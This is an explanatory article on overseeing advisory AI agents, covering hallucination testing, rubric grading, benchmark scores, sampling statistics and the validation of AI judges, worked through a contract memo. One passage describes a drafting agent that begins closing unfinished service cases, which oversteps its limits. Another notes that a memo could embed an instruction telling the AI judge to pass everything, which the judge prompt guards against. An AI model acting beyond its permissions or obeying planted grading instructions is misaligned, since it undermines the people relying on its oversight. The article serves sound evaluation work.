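# Oversight of Advisory AI Agents: Output Review, Hallucination Testing and Appropriate Reliance

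## Advisory agents and the points where their errors can be caught

An advisory AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that gathers information over several steps and produces a recommendation for a person who makes the decision. It might propose an investment portfolio, draft policy options for a government department, or advise a company on what its contracts allow. Oversight means finding the agent's mistakes before anyone acts on them.

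People try to catch an advisory agent's errors in three ways. In output quality review, they grade the agent's outputs against written standards. In hallucination testing, they measure how often the agent presents as fact something that is false or that its sources do not support. They also prepare the reviewer, the person who accepts, changes or rejects the output, to take good advice and turn down bad advice.

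### Answering, advising and acting

A chatbot that answers in one step produces its reply from what the model learned in training and what the user typed. An advisory agent runs searches, opens documents, picks out the relevant passages and then writes them up, but the reviewer may see only the write-up.

Other agents act by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems that produce text for humans to review with agents whose failures can cause harm before anyone can step in. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates levels of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. Two levels up, the agent books the meeting under delegated authority and notifies the user.

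Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish advice from action more sharply in *Separating Capability from Permission*, using a five-level scheme they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. At the second level, the agent produces recommendations, analyses and proposed steps, and people carry out everything. At the third, "failures become actions rather than advice". The levels describe what an organisation allows the agent to do, not what it is technically able to do. An agent that could email a customer is still advisory if it is only permitted to draft the email. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) makes the same point about lending. A human reviewer decides when an agent only summarises an applicant's file, but if the same model may refuse the loan, the lender has to be able to explain and audit the refusal.

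The label "consultant" has different meanings in this literature. It is the AI's role in one scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, but the human's role in the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), where the agent plans and carries out most of the task.

An agent meant only to advise can also end up acting. The Canadian guide describes a failure in which an agent is supposed only to draft replies to service requests, but the ticketing software treats certain replies as closing the case. During a surge of requests, the agent starts closing cases that staff have not finished. The guide therefore advises making it obvious when an agent is "suggesting versus doing".

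### One memo, from request to decision

Suppose a company is selling one of its divisions, which buys steel under a long-term supply contract. The company's lawyer asks an advisory agent for a memo on whether the seller can assign the contract (transfer it to the buyer) without the supplier's consent. Clause 12 requires consent but makes an exception for the sale of a whole business. A later amendment removes that exception where the buyer competes with the supplier. This buyer owns a steel mill, so the seller needs consent.

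**Request.** The lawyer may forget to mention the steel mill in the request. Even flawless research then leads to the wrong answer, and no hallucination test will detect the error. Training could teach users to include the facts of the deal. A rubric, the list of criteria a grader uses to mark one output, could require the memo to state its assumptions about the buyer.

**Search.** The agent may find the contract but miss the amendment. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI legal research tools, points out that searches of legal databases can also return similar wording from the wrong jurisdiction or period. After a failed search, the agent can do every later step correctly and still produce a wrong memo. Output quality review can catch a missed amendment if the grader has the complete file, but not if the grader only compares the memo with the documents the agent retrieved, because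 the amendment is not among them.

**Reading.** Even when the agent has both documents, it may apply the general rule and skip the special condition. *Hallucination-Free?* gives a reason to expect this in law: the model may have seen far more training text about the broad rule than about the exception. Checking the memo against the sources works well here because the amendment contradicts the memo.

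An advisory agent can introduce new errors when it drafts its findings as prose. It may state a notice period that appears in no document, or cite a real clause for a claim the clause does not support. Hallucination tests target these two errors. The agent may also present a doubtful conclusion as a flat "yes". Detecting this calls for a calibration test, which measures how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy.

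**Automatic check.** An AI judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's output, may now compare each statement with its source. It can pass bad statements and flag good ones, so somebody has to test the judge too. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents sharing a base model may fail in correlated ways. A judge that is given only the retrieved documents also can't detect what the search missed.

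**Human review.** The lawyer gets a page and a half of tidy prose with clause numbers. Opening clause 12 confirms the quotation but does not reveal the amendment. A lawyer who asks whether anyone has amended the clause finds the error, and preparing users largely means getting them to ask such questions. The citations may discourage them from asking. Microsoft warns in its guidance for product builders that merely including sources can make users trust an output more.

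**Decision.** The lawyer tells the deal team that no consent is needed, and the seller signs. A later review of a sample of finished memos might find the mistake. It would be too late to help this sale, but the search could be fixed before the next one.

### False, unsupported and missing

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the sources given for it do not support. *Hallucination-Free?* uses nearly the same definition for legal answers and has separate labels for the neighbouring cases. Applied sentence by sentence to the contract memo, its categories come out like this:

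| Sentence in the memo | True of the contract as amended? | Does the cited text support it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assignment normally needs the supplier's consent (clause 12)." | Yes | Yes | Accurate |
| "Assignment to a competitor needs consent (clause 12)." | Yes | No, only the amendment does | Hallucination (misgrounded) |
| "Assignment to a competitor needs consent." | Yes | No citation | Incomplete (ungrounded) |
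| "The supplier has 30 days to object (clause 12)." | No | No | Hallucination (incorrect) |
| "This sale needs no consent (clause 12)." | No | Yes, if one reads clause 12 alone | Hallucination (incorrect) |

The error in the last row costs the seller money, and a checker who compares the sentence with its citation will miss it. The misgrounded sentence in the second row is hard to catch for a different reason. It cites a real document, which the reader has to open, understand and compare with the claim, whereas an invented case is exposed when nobody can find it.

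Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two standards into formal terms. Let *R* be the reference text and *c* any single claim in an answer. The answer counts as a hallucination

- under reference faithfulness, if for some *c*, *R* does not support *c*;
- under factual correctness, if for some *c*, *R* contradicts *c*, or *c* is a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) and is untrue.

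Faithfulness and factual correctness give different results when an answer adds something true that the reference lacks. Only faithfulness counts the addition as a hallucination. An agent's file can also produce the reverse case, shown in the last row of the table, where the text supports a claim but is out of date. Both standards apply to the whole answer, so one wrong date in an otherwise sound memo is enough to make it count as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the right standard when a system works from supplied evidence, and *Hallucination-Free?* likewise suggests that tests of contract analysis should compare the output with the input. But the lawyer using the memo also needs to know whether its claims are true.

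According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), "hallucination" first meant text without grounding in the input, and as models improved it widened to include text that is wrong about the world. Vendors have used the term more narrowly. *Hallucination-Free?* cites a Thomson Reuters executive who appeared to mean only invented cases and statutes. It also reports that LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted as a hallucination and what total they divided by.

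Neither standard covers errors of omission. Suppose the memo accurately describes clause 12, draws no conclusion about this buyer and never mentions the amendment. It will mislead even though every sentence in it is true. Microsoft's guidance includes such cases in its definition of over-reliance, which is accepting output that is incorrect *or incomplete*. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* found that many guidelines tell users to check outputs without specifying what to look for beyond facts and clear biases, so they don't mention omissions. To notice an omission, a reviewer needs some independent idea of what the memo should contain.

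### From trust in machines to reliance on advice

Much of the vocabulary for the human side of oversight is older than language models and comes from cockpits, ships and control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called the operator's monitoring task impossible. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is inadequate, it is unclear by what standard a human should judge them.

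In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways that people's relationship with automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. An example would arguably be a firm that installs a memo agent and halves its lawyers' reading time in the same week.

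Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, or to overlook what it did not flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, as when a lawyer never looks for the amendment because the memo does not mention one. In a commission error, they follow the aid without verifying it or despite other evidence, as when a lawyer approves the memo with the amendment open on the desk.

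In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They give examples of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See want trust to match what the machine can do, function by function, so that a lawyer might trust an agent to quote clauses but doubt it on foreign case law. Even then, workload and time pressure can stop people from acting on their doubts, so a lawyer who distrusts the agent may still pass its memo at six in the evening.

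*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, applies the idea to language models. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the memo correctly calls for consent and a lawyer who remembers clause 12 overrules it. Researchers use these definitions to calculate rates, but the definitions are harder to apply to a memo than to an alarm. A memo can be right about consent and wrong about notice, often nobody has the correct answer at the time, and readers tend to take fluency and length as signs of accuracy.

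Researchers also disagree about what "appropriate" should mean. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld (2023) in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI looks sensible, but under an outcome-based definition it is inappropriate on the rare occasion when the AI errs. Fok and Weld propose a "strategy-graded" definition instead, under which deference is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better. That seems the fairer way to judge a reviewer, but the seller still bears the consequences of the outcome, so oversight has to count outcomes too.

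One such count is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a given check or reviewer detects. If ten memos in a hundred are wrong and the lawyer stops six of them, the catch rate is 60%. A lawyer who rejects every memo scores 100% but also throws away ninety good ones, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is the skill that matters. Catch rates also differ by type of error. A judge that finds every invented clause may detect none of the missing amendments, which is one reason several checks in a row can let through more errors than their separate scores suggest.

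### Why a human decision is not yet a safeguard

Advice from an agent can "indirectly degrade human decisions", as Zheng and colleagues note in their table of levels. This risk can be easy to miss because nothing happens until a person agrees to the advice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs adequate evidence, enough time to study it, and the authority and practical means to stop or change what happens next. Without these, approval is largely a formality. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains in plain words. An overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise the risk (epistemic access), command of their own conduct, unimpaired by exhaustion or drink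 (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

To catch the error in the contract memo, the lawyer needs to be able to notice it, which means having the amendment at hand or knowing enough to look for it. The lawyer also needs time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", and sixty contracts to clear by Friday is a heavy workload. The lawyer also needs to be free to object. If the chief executive has already told the board that the sale needs no consents, a correct objection may have no effect.

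These conditions can also weaken over time. The Canadian guide warns that employees under workload pressure begin to treat recommendations as decisions, and that people who stop practising a task become slower to notice when something is wrong. It asks departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and who will do it. Better models do not fully solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but that systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks. Microsoft's guidance adds that rare mistakes may be harder to detect.

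*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) questions whether the person who decides is an overseer. It defines an overseer as someone outside the normal chain of decision who is prepared to monitor the process and can intervene without taking part in every case. By this definition, the lawyer who approves the memo is not an overseer, because the approval is part of that chain. A colleague who reads a sample of each month's memos and can suspend the agent is an overseer. A firm that employs only the lawyer therefore has none. Under the definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight is effective if it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. This includes harm from the intervention itself, so oversight is less effective when a reviewer strikes out correct advice.

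## Reviewing output quality with rubrics and samples

A colleague who reads a sample of each month's memos needs a written standard for what counts as a bad memo before starting. Without one, the grade depends on who is reading and how good the previous memo was.

### Writing the criteria

For the steel contract, an expert would first read the whole file, amendment included, and write down what a correct memo has to contain. Only then would the expert look at the agent's work, which makes omissions easier to notice. The rubric might include these criteria:

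- The memo mentions that clause 12 requires the supplier's consent to an assignment.
- The memo mentions that the later amendment removes the exception where the buyer competes with the supplier.
- The memo notes that the buyer owns a steel mill, or sets out its assumptions about the buyer.
- The memo concludes that the seller needs consent.

Each criterion tests one thing and is either met or not met. "Deals adequately with the amendment" would be a poor criterion, because two lawyers could disagree about whether the same paragraph is adequate. Narrow criteria also help locate the fault. If the memo never mentions the amendment, the search probably failed. If the agent quotes the amendment but still advises the seller to go ahead, it had the information it needed and reasoned badly.

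Only an expert who has already solved the problem can write such a rubric, so writing one is most worthwhile for test tasks that the firm can run again whenever the agent changes. Live memos have no answer key, so the grader must either redo the research, which is slow, or use general questions, such as whether the memo states its assumptions and considers later amendments. These questions take less work to apply, but they miss errors that only someone who knows the file would see.

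Experts can't always say in advance what they value. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has lawyers compare two outputs for the same task and explain which they prefer and why, with no preset criteria. These preferences don't show how often the outputs are wrong, since the better of two memos can still contain errors, but the explanations can supply criteria that nobody had thought to write down.

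### Severity, blind grading and agreement

A pass-or-fail mark doesn't show how much a failure matters. The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a test of AI agents on legal work by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, grades hallucinations as material or minor. Material hallucinations would mislead a reader on a substantive point, while minor ones are real errors that are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. "This sale needs no consent" is clearly material, and a misspelt supplier's name is minor. The invented 30-day notice period is harder to place, because it matters only if somebody builds the deal timetable around it. Graders need worked examples of such cases, and they should grade by what would happen if the reader acted on the error, since some embarrassing mistakes are harmless.

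Graders also shouldn't know who or what wrote the memo. A lawyer who expects sloppy work from an AI will find faults, and the partner who chose the product may overlook them. Whoever runs the review can remove names and house formatting and mix in some memos by junior lawyers. This won't fully hide which memos are the agent's, since agents often write in a recognisable style. But grading the junior lawyers' memos also gives a human error rate, and without one it is hard to say whether an 8% error rate for the agent is good or bad.

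Even careful graders disagree, so two people should grade some of the outputs separately. Suppose two lawyers each read the same 100 memos and fail any that contain a material error:

| | Second lawyer passes | Second lawyer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer passes | 84 | 6 |
| First lawyer fails | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 90 memos, which sounds reassuring. But both lawyers pass most memos, so they would agree often even if they handed out grades at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

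*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each lawyer passes a memo. The first lawyer passes 90% and the second 88%. By chance they would both pass 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2% of the memos and both fail 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2%, so *p*ₑ is 0.804. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Under the customary labels, which BeLLMark's *Evaluation Methodology* also uses, a kappa from 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and one from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial".

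Both lawyers failed the same 6 memos and at least one failed 16, so the agent's error rate could be 6% or 16%, depending on whose judgments are right. Kappa depends on how common failures are. If each lawyer had failed half the memos, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so it is best to publish the table along with the coefficient. A low kappa on a single criterion often points to bad wording. The graders can discuss their disagreements, rewrite the criterion and try it on a fresh batch. They should calculate kappa from the grades they gave before that discussion, because persuading each other would raise it.

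### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one of the largest public sets of rubrics for advisory work. The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice and more than 75,000 expert-written criteria, or about 60 per task. Its designers split real client matters into the tasks a partner would give a junior lawyer.

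The instructions average only fifty words. In one task, an invented company, Crestview Software Solutions, is for sale at $458 million. The agent has to find the provisions in Crestview's contracts that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. It also has to work out which files to read, since they include eight important contracts and other papers that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

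The designers planted nine legal issues in these files and wrote 57 criteria to cover them. Each issue has four to nine criteria, on matters such as the underlying facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the memo notes that a particular licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Others require work across the whole file, such as adding up the total financial exposure or reconciling contracts that define "change of control" differently.

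A task counts as complete only if the memo meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the economics of the deal. That is reasonable for a memo somebody will act on. But the criteria also cover formatting, so a formatting slip fails a memo just as a missed consent does. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how often agents miss no more than one or two criteria, although that figure doesn't show whether the missed criteria were important.

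As the legal technology site LawNext points out, LAB's standard for good legal work comes from a company that sells legal AI. Its rubrics can also contain mistakes. *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a separate run of LAB by another testing firm, Vals AI, reports that Harvey had to correct its private set of 120 tasks by removing 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy and replacing a source document that didn't match its task. Under all-pass grading, an agent that misses one criterion fails the whole task, so those 17 criteria could have made up to 17 tasks impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the grading software had been hiding tracked changes from the judges, so they couldn't see what an agent had inserted or deleted.

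Harvey published its first results in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) report in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that the best model completed 7.1% of tasks. They also studied logs of how the agents worked. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and those that drafted without a later check scored 1.2 points lower. These are correlations, and stronger models may simply revise more. Still, reviewers can use the logs to find out why a memo failed, which they often can't tell from the finished memo.

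### How 93.6% of criteria became 14.2% of tasks

In July 2026 Artificial Analysis ran its own version on 120 private tasks, with a single AI judge. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models completed none. A firm that saw only the 93.6% might expect nearly finished work, but about six in seven of the model's memos still had something missing or wrong.

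Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 17 of 120 tasks, or 14.2%, which is if anything surprisingly high. If each criterion independently had a 93.6% chance of being met, a memo with 57 criteria would meet all of them with probability 0.936⁵⁷, or about 2%. At that rate, 120 tasks would produce two or three complete passes.

Its failures must therefore have clustered, with many in some memos and none in others. One likely cause is that the rubrics split each issue into several criteria, so an agent that overlooks a single clause can fail on the facts, severity, money and recommendation at once. If the criteria for each of the nine issues in the Crestview task passed or failed together, the same 93.6% pass rate would produce a complete memo 55% of the time (0.936⁹).

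Differences in difficulty between tasks could have the same effect. If the model met 98% of criteria on half the tasks and 89.2% on the rest, its average would still be 93.6%. With 57 independent criteria per task, it would complete about 32% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or 16% overall. This alone could account for the July result, and it's impossible to tell from the two published averages how much each cause contributed.

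Under either explanation, a lawyer who finds that the agent missed an amendment should recheck the rest of the memo before signing, rather than correct only that paragraph, because one failed criterion makes others more likely.

### Why a material hallucination cancels the score

A rubric can list what a good memo should contain, but not every false statement an agent might add. A memo could meet every criterion, including reporting the steel amendment correctly and reaching the right conclusion about consent, even if the agent also wrongly told the seller that the supplier has 30 days to object. A longer memo can also score higher because it has more chances to meet each criterion, and the rubric often has no way to penalise anything the agent invents.

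Version 1.1 of the Artificial Analysis test closes this gap by comparing every deliverable with the task's source documents. A deliverable with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets the entire rubric, but minor errors don't affect the score. Artificial Analysis says it added the check because Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers prefer. Three AI judges now grade each deliverable. If two of them find every criterion met and the deliverable has no material hallucination, the task counts as two-thirds of a pass. The headline score is the average over all tasks.

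Results from early December 2026 include these:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

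Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model among the top 15 entries but finished tenth. It made 1.68 material hallucinations per task, or about 200 across the 120 tasks, against about four for the leader, Astra for Law, a specialised product. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) described the original version as its general model with settings, tools and context for legal work. Its 20.8% isn't directly comparable with July's 14.2%, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tasks, the judges and the scoring rule.

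Comparing the Vals AI run with Artificial Analysis's results gives a rough idea of how the rule affects the rankings. The Vals AI run follows Harvey's own protocol, and its description mentions no separate hallucination check. In November, Qwen4 Max completed 21.3% of tasks in that run and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranks higher under Artificial Analysis's rule. The two firms also use different judges and software, so the rule may not be the only reason for the difference. The top model in the Vals AI run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of criteria and completed 27.1% of tasks.

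### How many outputs to review

A firm that produces thousands of memos can grade only some of them, and it should choose those at random. User complaints help find faults, but the firm can't estimate an error rate from them because users don't report errors they don't notice.

If reviewers grade *n* randomly chosen memos and find that a share *p* is wrong, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is

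*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 10 memos in a sample of 100 are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%, a margin of about 6 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would require grading about 385 memos, because halving the margin takes four times as large a sample. The total number of memos hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 385 works about as well for a pool of 50,000 as for one of 5,000.

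Small samples also make benchmark scores uncertain. With 120 tasks, Claude Fable 5's July score of 14.2% has a confidence interval of roughly 8% to 20%. The top two models in the current table are 5.8 points apart. If they had been tested on separate sets of 120 tasks, the margin of error on that difference would be almost 10 points, and the lead could be due to chance. Because both models did the same tasks, comparing their results task by task would give a more precise estimate. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for whether Harvey's tasks resemble a particular firm's work.

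The formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The rule of three covers this case. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean memos is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. A hundred memos without an error are therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, or 60 bad memos a year at a firm that produces 2,000. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes attorneys reviewing a Thomson Reuters product on 50 complex tasks. Finding no errors in 50 tasks would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

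These figures assume the graders notice every error, which is optimistic. If they catch only 60% of the wrong memos, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

Errors also differ in cost, so it makes sense to sample high-stakes work more heavily. Suppose an agent writes 900 routine memos and 100 high-stakes ones in a quarter, and the firm can afford to grade 140. A simple random sample would include about 14 of the high-stakes memos. Even if all 14 were fine, the error rate for that group could be as high as 19%. The firm could instead grade 50 high-stakes memos and 90 routine ones. Say it finds 6 errors in the 50 (12%) and 3 in the 90 (3.3%). To get the overall rate, it has to weight each group by its share of all the work:

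0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 3.3% = 4.2%

Dividing 9 errors by 140 memos gives 6.4%, which overstates the agent's error rate because the firm deliberately read a larger share of the difficult memos. A sample like this estimates how often the agent goes wrong, but it misses most individual errors. Deciding which memos a person must read before anyone uses them is a separate problem.

An estimate also goes out of date when the agent changes, even slightly. In the current Artificial Analysis results, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 8.1% at medium effort, 13.3% at high and 15.0% at maximum. A firm that lowers the effort setting to save money can't rely on a sample taken before the change.

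### Why one run misleads

Language models can give different answers to the same request. If the agent finds the steel amendment on Monday and misses it on Tuesday, a reviewer who grades only Monday's memo will record a success.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

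The same five models scored 100% on a more forgiving measure that gave credit for succeeding at least once, so they could solve the problems but did not do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the forgiving and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

An agent that scores 97% when it tries each request once might always fail on the same 3% of requests, or it might have a 3% chance of failing on any request. In the first case, the firm can find the pattern and keep those requests away from the agent. In the second, the agent would get ten requests in a row right only 74% of the time, and a list of difficult topics would not help. Reviewers need to run the same requests several times to tell which case they have.

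The exam's percentages don't carry over directly to contract memos. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The models also worked without tools or long searches. A memo that depends on dozens of steps can vary at more points, though an agent that rechecks its work may correct some of its mistakes.

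Some tests of agents require consistency. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a data-analysis test that runs each task five times and gives credit only if all five answers are correct. Artificial Analysis' version of LAB runs each task once, so the 20.8% result doesn't show whether Astra for Law would complete the same tasks on a second attempt.

A firm can do something similar by running each of a few dozen requests several times, with small changes in the wording. It shouldn't treat every run as a new memo when it calculates a confidence interval. If *m* requests are each run *k* times, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same request, the grades carry about as much information as *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) separate requests. With 20 requests, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 memos are equivalent to about 33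 separate requests. Repeats help expose inconsistency, but grading 100 different requests is a better use of the reviewers' time for estimating the overall error rate.

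## Using AI models to review the output

Lawyers can grade a few hundred memos at most, but an AI judge can read every memo the agent writes. The judge makes mistakes too, so its grades are useful only after someone has measured how often it is wrong.

### What the judge sees and returns

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. For its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the task instructions, the finished work and one or more criteria, and the judge returns "pass" or "fail" for each criterion. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore any text in the work that is addressed to it, because a memo could contain an instruction to pass everything.

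A judge can tell from the memo alone whether it concludes that the seller needs consent, but it needs the source document to check whether clause 12 gives the supplier 30 days to object. In AA-Briefcase, a test built on multi-week business projects, the rubric judges see the submitted work but not the source files it cites. Their instructions are to assess whether citations are present, specific and well-formed, so a false claim that cites a specific clause would pass.

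The hallucination check in the legal benchmark uses two judges, both of which work from the source documents. The first lists suspected false statements with quotations as evidence. The second checks each one against the documents and upholds it, dismisses it or merges it with another. This second review mainly reduces false alarms, and it can't recover an error that the first judge didn't list. The check also excludes legal correctness, so it wouldn't detect a memo that misstates what a statute means.

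### Comparing the judge with experts

To validate a judge, experts label a set of outputs as good or bad without seeing its verdicts, and the judge then grades the same outputs. Comparing the two gives the judge's catch rate (the share of bad outputs it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good outputs it flags). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a small example from scientific peer review, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review items were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones (87%) and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94 (3%).

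The experts need to label both the outputs the judge flagged and those it passed. A firm whose lawyers check only the flagged memos learns how many flags were wrong, but not what the judge missed. Bad memos may also be scarce. If a random sample of 100 memos contains 10 bad ones, the firm has only those 10 from which to estimate the share of bad memos the judge catches. Planting errors in good memos creates more test cases, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

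Simple agreement makes AI judges look more reliable than they are, as it does human graders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement explains part of the gap, and the 84.9% also excludes pairs that people rated as tied. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, the same judge's kappa was 0.84.

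A model that judges well on one benchmark may not do so on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A firm that wants to use a model to grade contract memos therefore needs a labelled set of contract memos to test it on.

### Correcting the measured error rate

Once the catch rate and false-alarm rate are known, they can correct the error rate that the judge reports. Let *s* be the share of outputs the judge flags, *c* its catch rate, *f* its false-alarm rate and *t* the true share of bad outputs. Flags come from bad outputs it catches and good outputs it flags by mistake:

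*s* = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Suppose a judge catches 60% of bad memos, wrongly flags 2% of good ones and flags 10% overall. The true error rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 13.8%. Out of 1,000 memos, the outcome would be:

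| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad memos | 83 | 55 | 138 |
| Good memos | 17 | 845 | 862 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

So 5.5% of all memos are bad and unflagged. A lawyer who reads only the flagged ones will never see them.

The same judge can also overstate the error rate. If only 1% of memos were bad, it would flag about 2.6%, and most of the flagged memos would be good.

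The corrected figure is only as precise as the rates used to calculate it. If the 60% catch rate was measured on 50 bad memos, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. That uncertainty alone means the true error rate could be from 11% to 18%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the catch rate and false-alarm rate are close together. With a catch rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, for example, a one-point change in the flagged share moves the estimate by 20 points.

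A judge's result is especially hard to interpret when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that detected only about a fifth of known error patterns and reported no errors in one batch. It concludes that a 0% result puts no limit on the true error rate without human checks. This conclusion is slightly too strong if the catch rate is known. If a judge caught 20% of bad outputs and flagged none of 100, the true error rate would probably be below 15%. But the paper's figure is a share of error patterns, not of bad outputs, so every output in the batch could have contained an error of a kind the judge never detects.

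The formula also assumes that the catch rate stays the same. A judge validated on invented notice periods may miss most omitted amendments, and an upgraded agent may make fewer of the obvious mistakes the judge used to catch. A new labelled set is needed when the types of error change or the agent is upgraded.

### Order, length and family

An AI judge comparing two outputs may favour one because of its position. Norman and colleagues presented pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Flash and Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased. Reviewers can detect this bias by swapping the order of the outputs, or avoid it by having the judge grade each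 output separately.

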